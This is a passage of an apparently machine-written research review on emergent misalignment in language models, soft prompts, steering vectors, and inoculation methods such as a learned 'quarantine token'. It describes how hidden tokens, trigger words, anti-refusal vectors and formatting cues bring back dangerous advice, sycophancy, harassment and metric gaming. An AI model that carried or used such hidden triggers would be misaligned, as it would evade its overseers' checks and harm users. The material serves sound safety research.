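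With 100 directly trained vectors, the average bias score fell from about 0.13 to 0.07, but the model gave more stereotyped answers. The error rate rose from 38.5% to 71.3%, while solving for $s$ shows that the share of errors that fit the stereotype fell from about 67% to 55%. Stereotyped answers therefore rose from about 26% to 39% of all responses to these questions, and answers against the stereotype rose even more, from 13% to 32%. The model seems to have become worse at recognising that it could not know the answer, rather than more prejudiced.

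This also casts doubt on an earlier use of soft prompts. *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) trained eight-vector prompts from 15 random seeds to measure the social bias already in frozen models. Its premise was that adding a few vectors would distort the measurement less than retraining the model would. Taraghi and colleagues' longer prompts distorted the answers greatly, so researchers need to check whether a short prompt does too before using it to measure bias.

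### Harm from the training or from the extra vectors

Taraghi and colleagues compare each soft prompt with a model that has nothing added to its input. Their figures therefore combine the effect of training the vectors with the effect of adding 20 to 100 unfamiliar vectors of any kind. The second effect could be large, because random vectors can change a model's test scores considerably.

Several details suggest that the soft prompts reduced safety by disrupting the model in general. Training LoRA on the same conversations did not reduce safety, so the conversations alone don't explain the harm. The group used a standard library's default settings, which start soft prompts from random vectors, and the learning rate for the results in the table was only 0.00002, so the vectors may have stayed close to their starting values. Training on code instead of conversation also gave a similar ranking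 of methods. Where soft prompts made conversation worse, safety tended to fall too, as expected from a general disruption.

Disruption could also make a model look safer. A garbled reply gives no help with fraud, so a guard model may label it safe. That might explain why the longer P-Tuning prompts slightly raised the safety score while making the model much worse at the bias questions.

Running the same tests with the untrained starting vectors would separate the two effects:

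$$\underbrace{y_{\text{trained}}-y_{\text{nothing}}}_{\text{total change}}=\underbrace{(y_{\text{trained}}-y_{\text{untrained}})}_{\text{from training}}+\underbrace{(y_{\text{untrained}}-y_{\text{nothing}})}_{\text{from extra vectors}}$$

Here $y$ is the score on any test. Until someone measures the middle quantity, $y_{\text{untrained}}$, the loss of refusals shows only that adding a soft prompt can be unsafe, not that harmless training makes a soft prompt unsafe.

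### Overconfidence in image classifiers

A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. The evidence on learned tokens comes from CLIP and similar models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written labels. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that learned prompts made CLIP more accurate but often severely overconfident. The problem depends heavily on the method. CoOp, which learns the vectors around each label from 16 pictures per class, had a calibration error of 12.45%, while MaPLe had 5.76%. In medical models, *MVC-Bench* (2026) found that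 calibration also depended on the wording that training started from.

An accuracy test would not detect overconfidence. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for soft prompts in chat models, or a direct test of whether these prompts make a model less truthful.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

An alarming side effect of training a model's weights is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave on unrelated requests. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described models that expressed sympathy for Nazism after learning to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* proposes that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that training tends to make it misbehave more broadly because the general solution is more stable and efficient.

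A steering vector can affect behaviour its training did not target, even when the model's weights stay fixed. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) froze a 14-billion-weight Qwen coding model and trained steering vectors, each on a single example of harmful code. These vectors alone often caused refusals, so Dunefsky added another vector to suppress the refusals. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used words beginning with "surveil" in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on which of four harmful-code vectors was used. It used no such words without steering or with the anti-refusal vector alone.

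On a question about gender roles, the anti-refusal vector by itself, used as a control, raised the number of answers containing "nurturing" from 0 to 26 of 100, about as many as two of the harmful-code vectors produced. Without this control, the increase with the harmful-code vectors would have looked like an effect of the harmful code.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, instead built their vector by fine-tuning a copy of the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on insecure code and taking the average difference in internal activity between the copy and the original. Adding this vector to the original's activity raised the rate of coherent harmful replies to two sets of dangerous requests from 0% to 23% and 35%, slightly more than in the fine-tuned copy (20% and 29%). These tests mainly measure whether the model stops refusing, which is a narrower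 failure than volunteering harmful views in answer to innocent questions.

Both experiments put the vector inside the network, whereas a learned token is part of the input. Input can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how prompts presented the same harmful answers. Presenting them as examples to follow raised misbehaviour on unrelated questions by 30 to 32 points in one Gemini model, but made no difference in several others.

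A soft prompt can consist of the embeddings of any text, so if a written prompt makes a model misbehave broadly, a soft prompt of the same length can too. It is not known whether training on a narrow task would find such a soft prompt. Dunefsky suggests that a steering vector generalises because it has too little capacity to memorise its example. This argument may not apply to learned tokens, since even one can encode a long passage of text. Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train a soft prompt on insecure code with the model's weights frozen and then ask the model unrelated questions.

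Such an experiment should record more than one score. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models trained on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. The researchers also warn that the usual tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment, a problem that also affects the soft-prompt results.

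### How benchmarks measure spillover from steering

Researchers have tested steering vectors for side effects much more thoroughly than learned tokens. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steer a model towards one goal, such as inventing fewer facts, and then test it on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour. They call the spillover entanglement:

$$\text{entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\big)^2}$$

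$P$ is the set of datasets outside the steered area, and $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$. Squaring makes improvements count as much as losses, which suits a test of specificity. But an average can hide an effect concentrated in a few datasets. If the score on one of ten datasets changes by 30 points and the other scores stay the same, entanglement is only 9.5 points.

In three small models, steering barely affected reasoning. But suppressing refusals also made the models more sycophantic, and steering them away from inventing facts shifted the political views they expressed, by up to 25% to the right in some cases and 28% to the left in others. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) similarly found that steering typically changed accuracy on two general tests by less than 5%. It also made attempts to talk the model out of its refusals succeed more often,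 an effect that testing general accuracy alone would have missed.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects more comprehensively in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered about 50 behaviours one at a time in each of three models and had a judge model score every reply on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a reliable side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects came from the steering vectors' content. The same control might give a very different result for learned tokens, because random input vectors can change a model's accuracy substantially.

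About 64% of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. For example, steering towards elaborate answers also increased initiative and depth of explanation. If learned tokens follow the same pattern, the words for short answers described earlier would also make a model explain less and take less initiative.

Ong and colleagues also found that side effects often aren't mutual. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. In their tests, similarity explained at most 23% of the variation. An auditor should therefore be wary of judging a learned token safe because its vector is far from a harmful word's vector.

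*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including written prompts and LoRA, on two Gemma models. Every steering method that produced a stronger target effect than a good written prompt also produced more side effects. In the smaller model, the written prompt raised the presence of the target concept by 0.96 on a two-point scale and lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.11. The strongest steering method in the same comparison raised the concept by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. With requests in other languages, the loss of relevance grew to 0.20 for the prompt and 0.58 for the steering method, although the concept appeared as reliably as before.

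None of those 23 methods, nor any of the five that Siu and colleagues tested, is a learned input token. The closest tests are Hewitt and colleagues' trial of new words on AxBench and Radevski and colleagues' comparison with activation steering, which checked little beyond the target behaviour and the general quality of the answers.

### What a sufficient test would record

A test of a learned token would need several comparisons, because no single baseline separates the possible causes of a side effect:

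| Compare the trained token with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| No added token | The total change that users would experience |
| Untrained vectors, equal in number and length, and the starting vectors | The effect of training |
| A token trained on the same examples with the chosen and rejected answers shuffled | The effect of the target behaviour, apart from the style and subject of the data |
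| A written instruction for the same behaviour | Side effects beyond those of an ordinary request |

Yang and colleagues apply a version of the third comparison to steering vectors by splitting the training examples at random, so that the labels carry no information.

Each comparison should test both behaviours closely related to the target and behaviours further from it. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) does this with a vector meant to reduce needless refusals. It checks general abilities such as mathematics, whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and whether it still refuses them when the user adds text designed to defeat refusals. A learned token would also need tests of factual accuracy, calibration and social bias, with a separate check that the replies are coherent.

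The test needs enough requests to detect damage limited to one category. If 20% of replies are unsafe, a score based on 330 requests has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. For a single category of 30 requests, the standard error is 7.3 points, so even a ten-point loss could be chance. Repeating the training from several random seeds would show whether a side effect is typical of the method or specific to one vector.

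None of this requires an unusual amount of compute. Ong and colleagues mapped one steering vector's effects on 67 behaviours using 1,920 replies, 20 for each of 96 prompts. Generating the same number for the trained token and each of five comparison conditions would take 11,520 replies in total.

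## A token meant to confine unsafe behaviour learned in training

Training data often mix useful skills with unwanted behaviour, and developers can't always separate the two. One response is to train on all of the data and mark the unwanted part with a token, hoping that the model will show the unwanted behaviour only when the token is present. The model has to learn this through changes to its weights, so developers lose the guarantee of containment that a frozen model provides and have to test for containment instead.

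### Control codes and tags for good and bad text

Early work used such tokens to control style. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion weights on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a control code at the start of each passage to mark its source, such as Wikipedia, horror stories or product reviews. The model learned the probability of a text $x$ given its code $c$, one token at a time:

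$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the horror code and a positive customer review under the reviews code. An auditor can interpret these codes more easily than a vector found by an optimiser, because each code stands for a known part of the training text. But a code also makes the model reproduce whatever else that text had in common, such as the 4.0 rating that came with the knife review.

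In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) automatically scored each sentence or line of the training text, then put a "good" tag before those above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. The model still learned from the offensive text, but when used it always started from the "good" tag. In models with 124 million weights, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that the researchers also set the probability of generating either tag to zero in the toxicity tests, so that the model could not produce a "bad" tag halfway through an answer and continue accordingly.

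These models behave well when a token is present, but to confine unsafe behaviour, a developer needs a model that behaves well unless a token is present.

### Training on a flaw while asking for it

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) try this with a plain-English prompt. When training on flawed examples, the developer includes a system prompt that requests the flaw, then removes the prompt afterwards. In a harmless test, the team trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompt instructed the model to speak Spanish, it later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompt instructed it to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

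The method also removed most of the emergent misalignment that insecure code causes, although the model continued to write insecure code.

The group's explanation is that the prompt makes the flaw less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The arithmetic for a single next token shows why. If $s$ is the score that the model gives the correct token before converting scores to probabilities, and $p$ is the resulting probability, then

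$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}=-(1-p).$$

Suppose the next token of a flawed answer has a probability of 0.05 without the prompt and 0.9 with it. The prompt then reduces training's upward push on that token's score from 0.95 to 0.1. In line with this, only prompts that described the flaw worked on insecure code, and a prompt with nearly the same wording but no mention of the flaw did not.

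A prompt can also work through an association that the model has recently learned. Tan and colleagues first taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals while calling it by one of these names. Calling it "Bob" reduced its later use of Spanish about as much as the plain instruction did, but "Alice" was less effective at reducing capitals. A developer could therefore give an arbitrary name a meaning and use it for inoculation, but not reliably.

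### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

Some of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come from what Riché and Warncke (2026) call conditionalisation. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* shows that a model can tie whatever it learns to any prompt that stays the same throughout training. A fixed prompt unrelated to the flaw, such as one that cast the model as a chess player, sometimes reduced the flaw too. Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed traits that the researchers wanted to keep. When the researchers used many paraphrases instead of one fixed prompt, the wanted traits often came back, but so did some of the unwanted ones.

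This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that irrelevant prompts don't work. The effect varies between setups, and in a version of the Spanish-and-capitals test, irrelevant prompts strengthened both traits. Riché and Warncke also used weaker models and mostly one training run per result. They conclude that conditionalisation explains part of the benefit of inoculation in some cases, but can't determine how much.

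If a model has tied a flaw to its training prompt, similar prompts may bring the flaw back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this after three common remedies: inoculation, diluting bad data with good data, and training on good data afterwards. The table gives their GPT-4o results for the last two. "Related questions" contain a cue from the bad data, such as a mention of the sea or a request to format the answer as code.

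| Training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, related questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversation | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | near zero | 0.41% |

The last row shows that later training on good data removed most, but not all, of the problem. Inoculation gave a more extreme result when researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. With inoculation, it rarely did so in nine of ten training runs, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate in those nine to nearly 100%.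 Prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt also raised the rate substantially, as did one that forbade the behaviour. A second inoculation prompt left a much narrower set of triggers, so the extent of the leak depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

Two changes to the training data reduced the misalignment that the inoculation prompt later brought out. When GPT-4.1 learned from deliberately wrong answers that it had written itself, the prompt brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers came from a reasoning model and included its reasoning. The rate was 6.3% when the answers came from the same model but the researchers had deleted the reasoning, so the reasoning text accounts for only part of the drop.

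This matters for commercial models because Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting to train Claude. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the company found that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and reasoning. Those tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the model would respond to similar prompts.

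*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a frozen LoRA module that already produces the flaw. The developer attaches the module during training and detaches it before release. The unexpected triggers were much weaker than with inoculation prompting. However, the paper's estimates of the method's overall performance are uncertain, and it remains unclear how much better it is than the best alternatives.

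### The quarantine token

A new token might also avoid the problem, because ordinary prompts would not contain it or anything that shares its meaning. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. The difficulty is that inoculation relies on what a model already associates with the prompt, and a new token has no associations. The researchers therefore taught the model what their "quarantine token" meant before exposing it to the bad data:

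1. **Documents about the token.** They took a base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super with 120 billion weights, and trained all its weights on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. These mostly show an AI behaving dangerously in "quarantine mode", with comments explaining that it behaves well elsewhere. They mixed in 300 million tokens from the model's earlier training to limit forgetting.
2. **Chat training.** The model learned to hold a conversation from 200,000 examples that never mention the token.
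3. **Risky advice.** They trained it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. The system prompt contained the quarantine token, in one of 64 wordings. They trained separate models on the original answers and on versions in German, capitals, Shakespearean English and verse.
4. **Tests without the token.** They asked 280 new questions on the same three subjects and ran six broader tests, covering behaviour such as deception, power-seeking and compliance with forbidden requests.

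This stage of training on documents, between a model's main training and its chat training, is called midtraining. The researchers excluded predictions of the quarantine token from the loss, so the model learned to respond to the token but did not learn to write it. An otherwise identical model that learned to write the token was markedly less safe afterwards, and the researchers don't know why.

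The control model was not trained on the documents but had the same risky-advice training with the same system prompts. Without the token, it gave misaligned answers to 49% of the questions on the three subjects, compared with 21% for the model trained on the documents. On the broader tests, the rates were 41% and 17%. The documents therefore more than halved the misalignment but fell far short of containing it.

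The models mostly kept the harmless styles without the token. Models trained on answers in German, for example, often still used German, and adding the token made each style only slightly more common. This selectivity was the aim, since a developer wants to keep what the model learns from the useful part of the data. But this was an easy test because the model probably knew all four styles already. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether a model could learn a new skill from data marked with the token and then use that skill without the token.

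The researchers also trained a model on the same risky advice with an ordinary plain-English inoculation prompt, in 64 paraphrases. This model gave less dangerous advice on the three subjects than any of the quarantine models, did about as well on the broader tests and carried over the harmless styles better. A token with no prior meaning therefore had no clear advantage here, despite the extra stage of training.

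### What the token brings back

When the researchers put the token in the system prompt, misalignment rose sharply to about the level of the control model under the same prompt, so the model still had the risky behaviour.

The token also did more than bring back bad advice. On a multiple-choice personality test, the model's scores for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness rose from low to near the top of the scale, while its scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness fell. All five versions of the model changed in the same direction on these traits. These broad effects aren't surprising, because the documents show many kinds of bad behaviour in quarantine mode, and training on risky advice alone can cause broad misalignment. But an auditor who knew only that the risky-advice conversations carried the token would have underestimated its effects.

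Three more sets of documents tested whether the token's taught meaning mattered. In one, the token makes an AI relate everything to baking; in another, it makes an AI relate everything to the Golden Gate Bridge; and in the third, it has no effect. The table gives the average reduction in misalignment when the token is absent, in percentage points, compared with a model given no documents.

| Subject of the documents | Risky-advice questions | Broader tests |
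|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 31.5 | 20.3 |
| Baking, the bridge or no effect | 9.3 | 13.3 |

On the broader tests, documents unrelated to unsafe behaviour produced about two thirds of the reduction. Models trained on them also became about as misaligned as the others when the token was present. O'Brien and colleagues infer that the risky-advice training ties the behaviour to the token, whatever the documents are about. Conditionalisation could produce this result, since the token was the most consistent feature of that training. Although the researchers wrote every document, the documents' description of the token is a poor guide to what it does.

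### Sensitivity to the amount of data and model size

Adding documents reduced misalignment only up to a point. The researchers trained nine models on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of documents. The smallest amount had little effect. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens, at 26% on the three subjects and 19% on the broader tests, then rose to 38% and 26% at 1.8 billion. They suggest that with too many examples, a model may learn the bad behaviour without the condition attached to it.

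The method did not work in a 30-billion-weight model of the same family. In a 550-billion-weight model, it clearly reduced misalignment on the broader tests but not on the risky-advice questions. Documents about harmless behaviour also worked about as well in that model as those about unsafe behaviour. The researchers had tuned the method only for the 120-billion-weight model, so better settings might help at the other sizes. Even so, a developer could not assume that a token tested on one model would confine behaviour in another.

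### The leak through related words

To look for conditional misalignment, O'Brien and colleagues added a single ordinary word to the system prompt, describing the model's situation as a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation. None of these prompts contained the token. The last column below shows how much of the documents' benefit each word cancelled on the risky-advice questions:

$$\text{benefit lost}=\frac{\text{rate with the word}-0.21}{0.49-0.21}$$

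| Word in the system prompt | Risky-advice questions | Broader tests | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% | 0% |
| "Sandbox" | 38% | 27% | 61% |
| "Simulation" | 43% | 33% | 79% |
| "Quarantine" | 51% | 37% | 107% |

The model did slightly worse on these questions with "quarantine" in the prompt than the control did without any such word. Before the risky-advice training, all four prompts gave misalignment rates of 0% or 2%, so the words alone did not cause the bad answers.

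The researchers kept "quarantine" out of the synthetic documents except as part of the token's name, and the model received the token as a single unit with no visible spelling. The model probably connected the word with the token because the documents describe a controlled setting for research, which is close to what all three English words mean. The wording of the test prompts may also have contributed, because they used the same kind of sentence as some of the training prompts. Testing an unrelated word in the same kind of sentence would separate the two explanations, but O'Brien and colleagues don't report such a test.

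### When the model learns from reward

The researchers also used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for dangerous advice while the token was in its system prompt. Without any protection, misalignment rose almost to its maximum. The model trained on documents about all the kinds of unsafe behaviour stayed safe in every run when the token was absent, while ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one. This is the token's best result, but it may be partly luck, because another model trained on a fresh set of documents of the same kind and size did far worse.

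In a second experiment, the reward also depended on following detailed formatting instructions, and misalignment became partly tied to them. Even without the token, adding similar instructions to a question made the quarantine models noticeably more misaligned, but it barely affected the model trained with ordinary inoculation prompts. A developer could therefore leave the token out of every prompt and still trigger the behaviour with a harmless formatting request.

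The models also responded to the token more than to the sentence around it. When the system prompt stated that the model was *not* in quarantine mode, all three runs still showed some misalignment, and one was misaligned on both sets of questions. A user could therefore trigger misaligned behaviour by mentioning the token, even to say that the mode was off.

The researchers blocked the model from writing the token, but it still referred to the mode in other ways. With the token in the system prompt, the model sometimes attributed its advice to a mode with an invented name, or called its own state "quarantined". The tests of related words suggest that such phrases could keep the behaviour going later in a conversation, even without the token. But those tests only covered words in the system prompt, so the effect of words in the model's earlier answers is unknown.

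## Hiding an unwanted trait behind a token that users cannot type

A user who types an English inoculation prompt into the finished model can bring back the behaviour that the prompt was meant to confine. The quarantine token was not English, but ordinary words with a related meaning still brought the behaviour back. In November 2026, Africa and Holmes published neologism inoculation prompting (NIP), which replaces the English sentence with a learned token and deletes that token before release.

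### How the method works

The first stage trains the token on a frozen model. For each unwanted trait, the researchers collected about 1,000 matched pairs, each with a request, an answer that shows the trait and an answer that doesn't. They turned these into six kinds of exercise. With reckless sports advice as the trait, they are:

| Exercise | What the model receives | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
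| Naming | An answer, and a request to name its distinctive behaviour | The token if the answer is reckless, a plain word if not |
| Recognition | An answer, and the question whether it contains the token's behaviour | Yes or no |
| Comparison | Two answers, and the question which has more of it | A or B |
| Counterfactual | A reckless answer and three possible edits | The edit that would remove the behaviour |
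| Description | An answer, and a request for a one-sentence description | A sentence containing the token if the answer is reckless |
| Directive | A request followed by "Give me a [token] answer" | The reckless answer |

Hewitt and colleagues trained their words with directives alone. Africa and Holmes added the other five so that the model would learn to talk about the trait as well as show it. Naming and description require the model to write the token, so the token has an output vector $u$ as well as an input embedding $e$. Both start as copies of the vectors for "thing". The loss for a question $q$ with correct output $a$ is

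$$\mathcal{L}(e,u)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\big[\log p_{\theta,e,u}(a\mid q)\big]+0.1\sum_{v\in\{e,u\}}\max(0,\lVert v\rVert-m)^2$$

The first term falls as the correct output becomes more probable, averaged over its tokens. The second is zero until a vector grows longer than $m$, the median length of the model's ordinary embeddings. The resulting two vectors take up about 20 kilobytes.

The second stage freezes those vectors and fine-tunes the model with LoRA on 5,000 examples. In half of them, the system prompt is the token and nothing else, and the answer shows both the unwanted trait and a trait that the developer wants to keep. The other half are clean examples, with varied system prompts and answers that show only the wanted trait. With $\phi$ for the LoRA weights, $s$ for the system prompt, $x$ for the request and $y$ for the answer, the loss is

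$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\sum_{(s,x,y)}\log p_{\theta+\phi,\,e,u}(y\mid s,x)$$

This is the plain likelihood loss. It has no term for containment, so only the clean half of the data discourages the model from showing the trait without the token.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, introduced the use of clean examples with English prompts, in a method called stratified inoculation prompting (SIP). They repeated a small set of clean examples, 5% of the data, until it made up a quarter of training. Across six pairs of traits, models trained with SIP showed the unwanted trait much less often under prompts that didn't request it than models trained with ordinary inoculation, and they kept more of the wanted trait.

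In the third stage, the developer releases the fine-tuned model without the token's two vectors. The tokeniser splits anything a user types into old tokens, so users cannot type the missing one. The developer still has to measure containment because the second stage changed the weights.

### Results on harmful advice

Africa and Holmes tested three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and repeated each fine-tuning run with three random seeds. Three of their four main tasks used reckless advice about extreme sports, money or medicine. The fourth used unpopular tastes in art and design. In all four, the wanted trait was a sentence or more of historical background. They report three measures:

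- **Trigger rate:** the share of misaligned answers to eight general questions when the system prompt is the English inoculation prompt or one of four close variants.
- **Leakage:** the strength of the unwanted trait in answers on the task's own subject, under six kinds of system prompt that don't ask for it. For advice, a judge model scores danger from 0 to 1.
- **Retention:** the share of answers on that subject that include historical background, with a neutral system prompt or none.

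The table gives the results for sports advice. Each cell lists Qwen, Gemma and OLMo in that order.

| Method | Trigger rate (%) | Leakage | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2 / 38.7 / 1.7 | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 90 / 95 / 50 |
| Ordinary inoculation prompt | 43.9 / 28.7 / 13.9 | 0.29 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 19 / 14 / 26 |
| SIP | 32.1 / 19.5 / 12.2 | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 96 / 77 / 49 |
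| SIP with NIP's clean examples | 27.9 / 14.6 / 7.2 | 0.13 / 0.11 / 0.21 | 97 / 86 / 59 |
| NIP | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 99 / 89 / 49 |

When a user typed the English prompt, Qwen gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after SIP and 0.1% of the time after NIP. Giving SIP the same clean examples as NIP hardly changed its rate, so the extra data don't explain the difference. OLMo fine-tuned without inoculation gave misaligned answers with the English prompt only 1.7% of the time, compared with 12.2% after SIP, so training with that prompt created most of the effect that NIP avoids on this model.

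The pattern was similar for advice about money and medicine, where NIP's trigger rate never exceeded 7.6%. The fourth task is less informative because the original Qwen and Gemma models already gave answers the judge rated misaligned when asked for unpopular tastes. Ordinary typed prompts rarely brought back the sports or finance trait, but more determined attempts recovered part of it in some models.

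NIP's advantage is confined to the trigger. With nothing typed, its leakage is about the same as SIP's.

### The wanted trait that went missing on OLMo

After NIP, OLMo lost some of the behaviour the developer wanted to keep. It included historical background in 15% of its answers on medical advice, compared with 55% after SIP, and in 27% of its answers on finance, compared with 47%. OLMo kept this behaviour after SIP with the same clean examples and after a version of NIP that skipped the first stage, so the loss comes from training the token.

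This is a failure of specificity, because fine-tuning tied the token to some of the history in the labelled answers as well as to the reckless advice. Africa and Holmes found traces of this by converting the models' hidden states into the words they make more likely. In OLMo, the sports token made "originated" and "Began" more likely. In Qwen, it did the same for "modern" and Chinese words for "originates from", which are also ways to open a historical account.

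They tried to prevent this by putting historical background into both answers of every matched pair, so that the background would not predict the trait. This is the standard remedy for an accidental correlation, but retention fell to 16–21% on OLMo and also dropped on Gemma. Doubling the number of distinct clean examples helped only a little, raising retention on OLMo's finance task from about 27% to 30%.

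### Failures on sycophancy and harassment

NIP worked on a dataset of answers that game an evaluation metric, where its trigger rate was 0% to 3.4%, compared with 4.0% to 14.7% for SIP. It failed on two other tasks. In the training data for one, an assistant agrees with whatever answer the user proposes to a greatest-common-divisor problem. The training data for the other contain abusive replies to people who have posted an opinion and invited others to change it.

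For these tasks, both measures below use the task's own trait. Sycophancy is the percentage of wrong answers that the model affirmed, and harassment is a score out of 100.

| Task and model | English prompt typed: untouched model / SIP / NIP | No request for the trait: no inoculation / SIP / NIP |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen | 51 / 50 / 62 | 30 / 18 / 27 |
| Sycophancy, OLMo | 19 / 33 / 27 | 15 / 15 / 18 |
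| Harassment, Qwen | 59 / 25 / 50 | 25 / 18 / 20 |
| Harassment, Gemma | 13 / 25 / 54 | 23 / 20 / 20 |
| Harassment, OLMo | 65 / 26 / 41 | 9 / 20 / 20 |

The English prompt for harassment is an instruction to write a mean and disrespectful reply, which the original Qwen and OLMo models already obey. NIP can't remove an ability that a model had before training. This doesn't explain the result on Gemma, where the original model scored 13 and the NIP model scored 54.

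NIP failed differently on sycophancy. Qwen still affirmed wrong answers nearly as often as it did with no inoculation, even when nobody asked it to. The token got 90% of its practice questions right, so bad training doesn't explain this. A second token, trained on pairs that matched the fine-tuning data more closely, left just as much unprompted sycophancy. The model had learned to agree in general, and hiding a token doesn't prevent behaviour that appears without it.

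The target may be part of the problem. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested English inoculation prompts on a rebuilt version of the same task. Placing the prompt after the user's message cut agreement with wrong answers by 21 points on average, but the model genuinely corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time. It mostly refused, avoided taking a position, or kept the user's reasoning while appearing to disagree. A method might therefore score well on Africa and Holmes's measure, which counts only affirmations, without producing correct answers.

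### A copied word and a random vector

Once the developer deletes a new token, users cannot type it, with or without the first stage. Africa and Holmes therefore tested whether that stage is needed by putting two untrained tokens through the same fine-tuning and removal as NIP's token.

The first kept its starting vectors, which were copied from "thing". By trigger rate alone, it was almost as good as the trained token. On Qwen sports its rate was 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for NIP and 28% for SIP with the same clean examples. Most of the improvement over SIP therefore comes from not using English, and very little from training the token.

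But the trigger rate measures only the effect of English descriptions of the trait, and the more obvious way to imitate a token copied from "thing" is to type "thing". Using "thing" as the system prompt on Qwen raised the danger score 0.47 above the untouched model's, nearly as much as the token itself did (0.52). Users can't type the copied token, but they can type "thing", which has the same embedding. In models fine-tuned under the trained token, typing variants of "thing" had no such effect.

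The second control was a random vector of typical length, which corresponds to no word. On Qwen, typing the single letter "z" raised danger by 0.27. On a coding task, the unwanted trait was writing programs that pass only the test shown, and the random vector's models did this unprompted 4 to 11 times as often as NIP's models. The random vector came close to the trained token only on Gemma's sports advice.

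The letter "z" works because the model seems to have learned to respond to the form of the system prompt, which was always one token long. Africa and Holmes measured how far a label moves the model's hidden state and how much of that movement a random typed token reproduces. The random token typically reproduced 45% to 100% of the movement for the untrained tokens and 12% to 40% for the trained token.

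*Inoculation prompting hides misalignment*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes something similar with English sentences. It reports fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on bad medical advice, with irrelevant statements such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all" in the prompt. When prompted with statements it had not been fine-tuned on, about the Sahara, Venus and pianos, the model gave misaligned answers 17% to 24% of the time, while the original model gave none. An instruction to use complete sentences had no such effect. The model may have tied the behaviour to factual statements in general, which would hide it poorly because real system prompts are full of them.

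### Training an English label on the same exercises

The matched pairs might improve any label, so Africa and Holmes trained the English prompt on the same exercises and then used it for inoculation. The table averages leakage and trigger rate over the sports and finance tasks on all three models.

| Label | Untrained | Trained on the matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English, which users can type | 0.126 leakage, 17.9% trigger | 0.123 leakage, 25.7% trigger |
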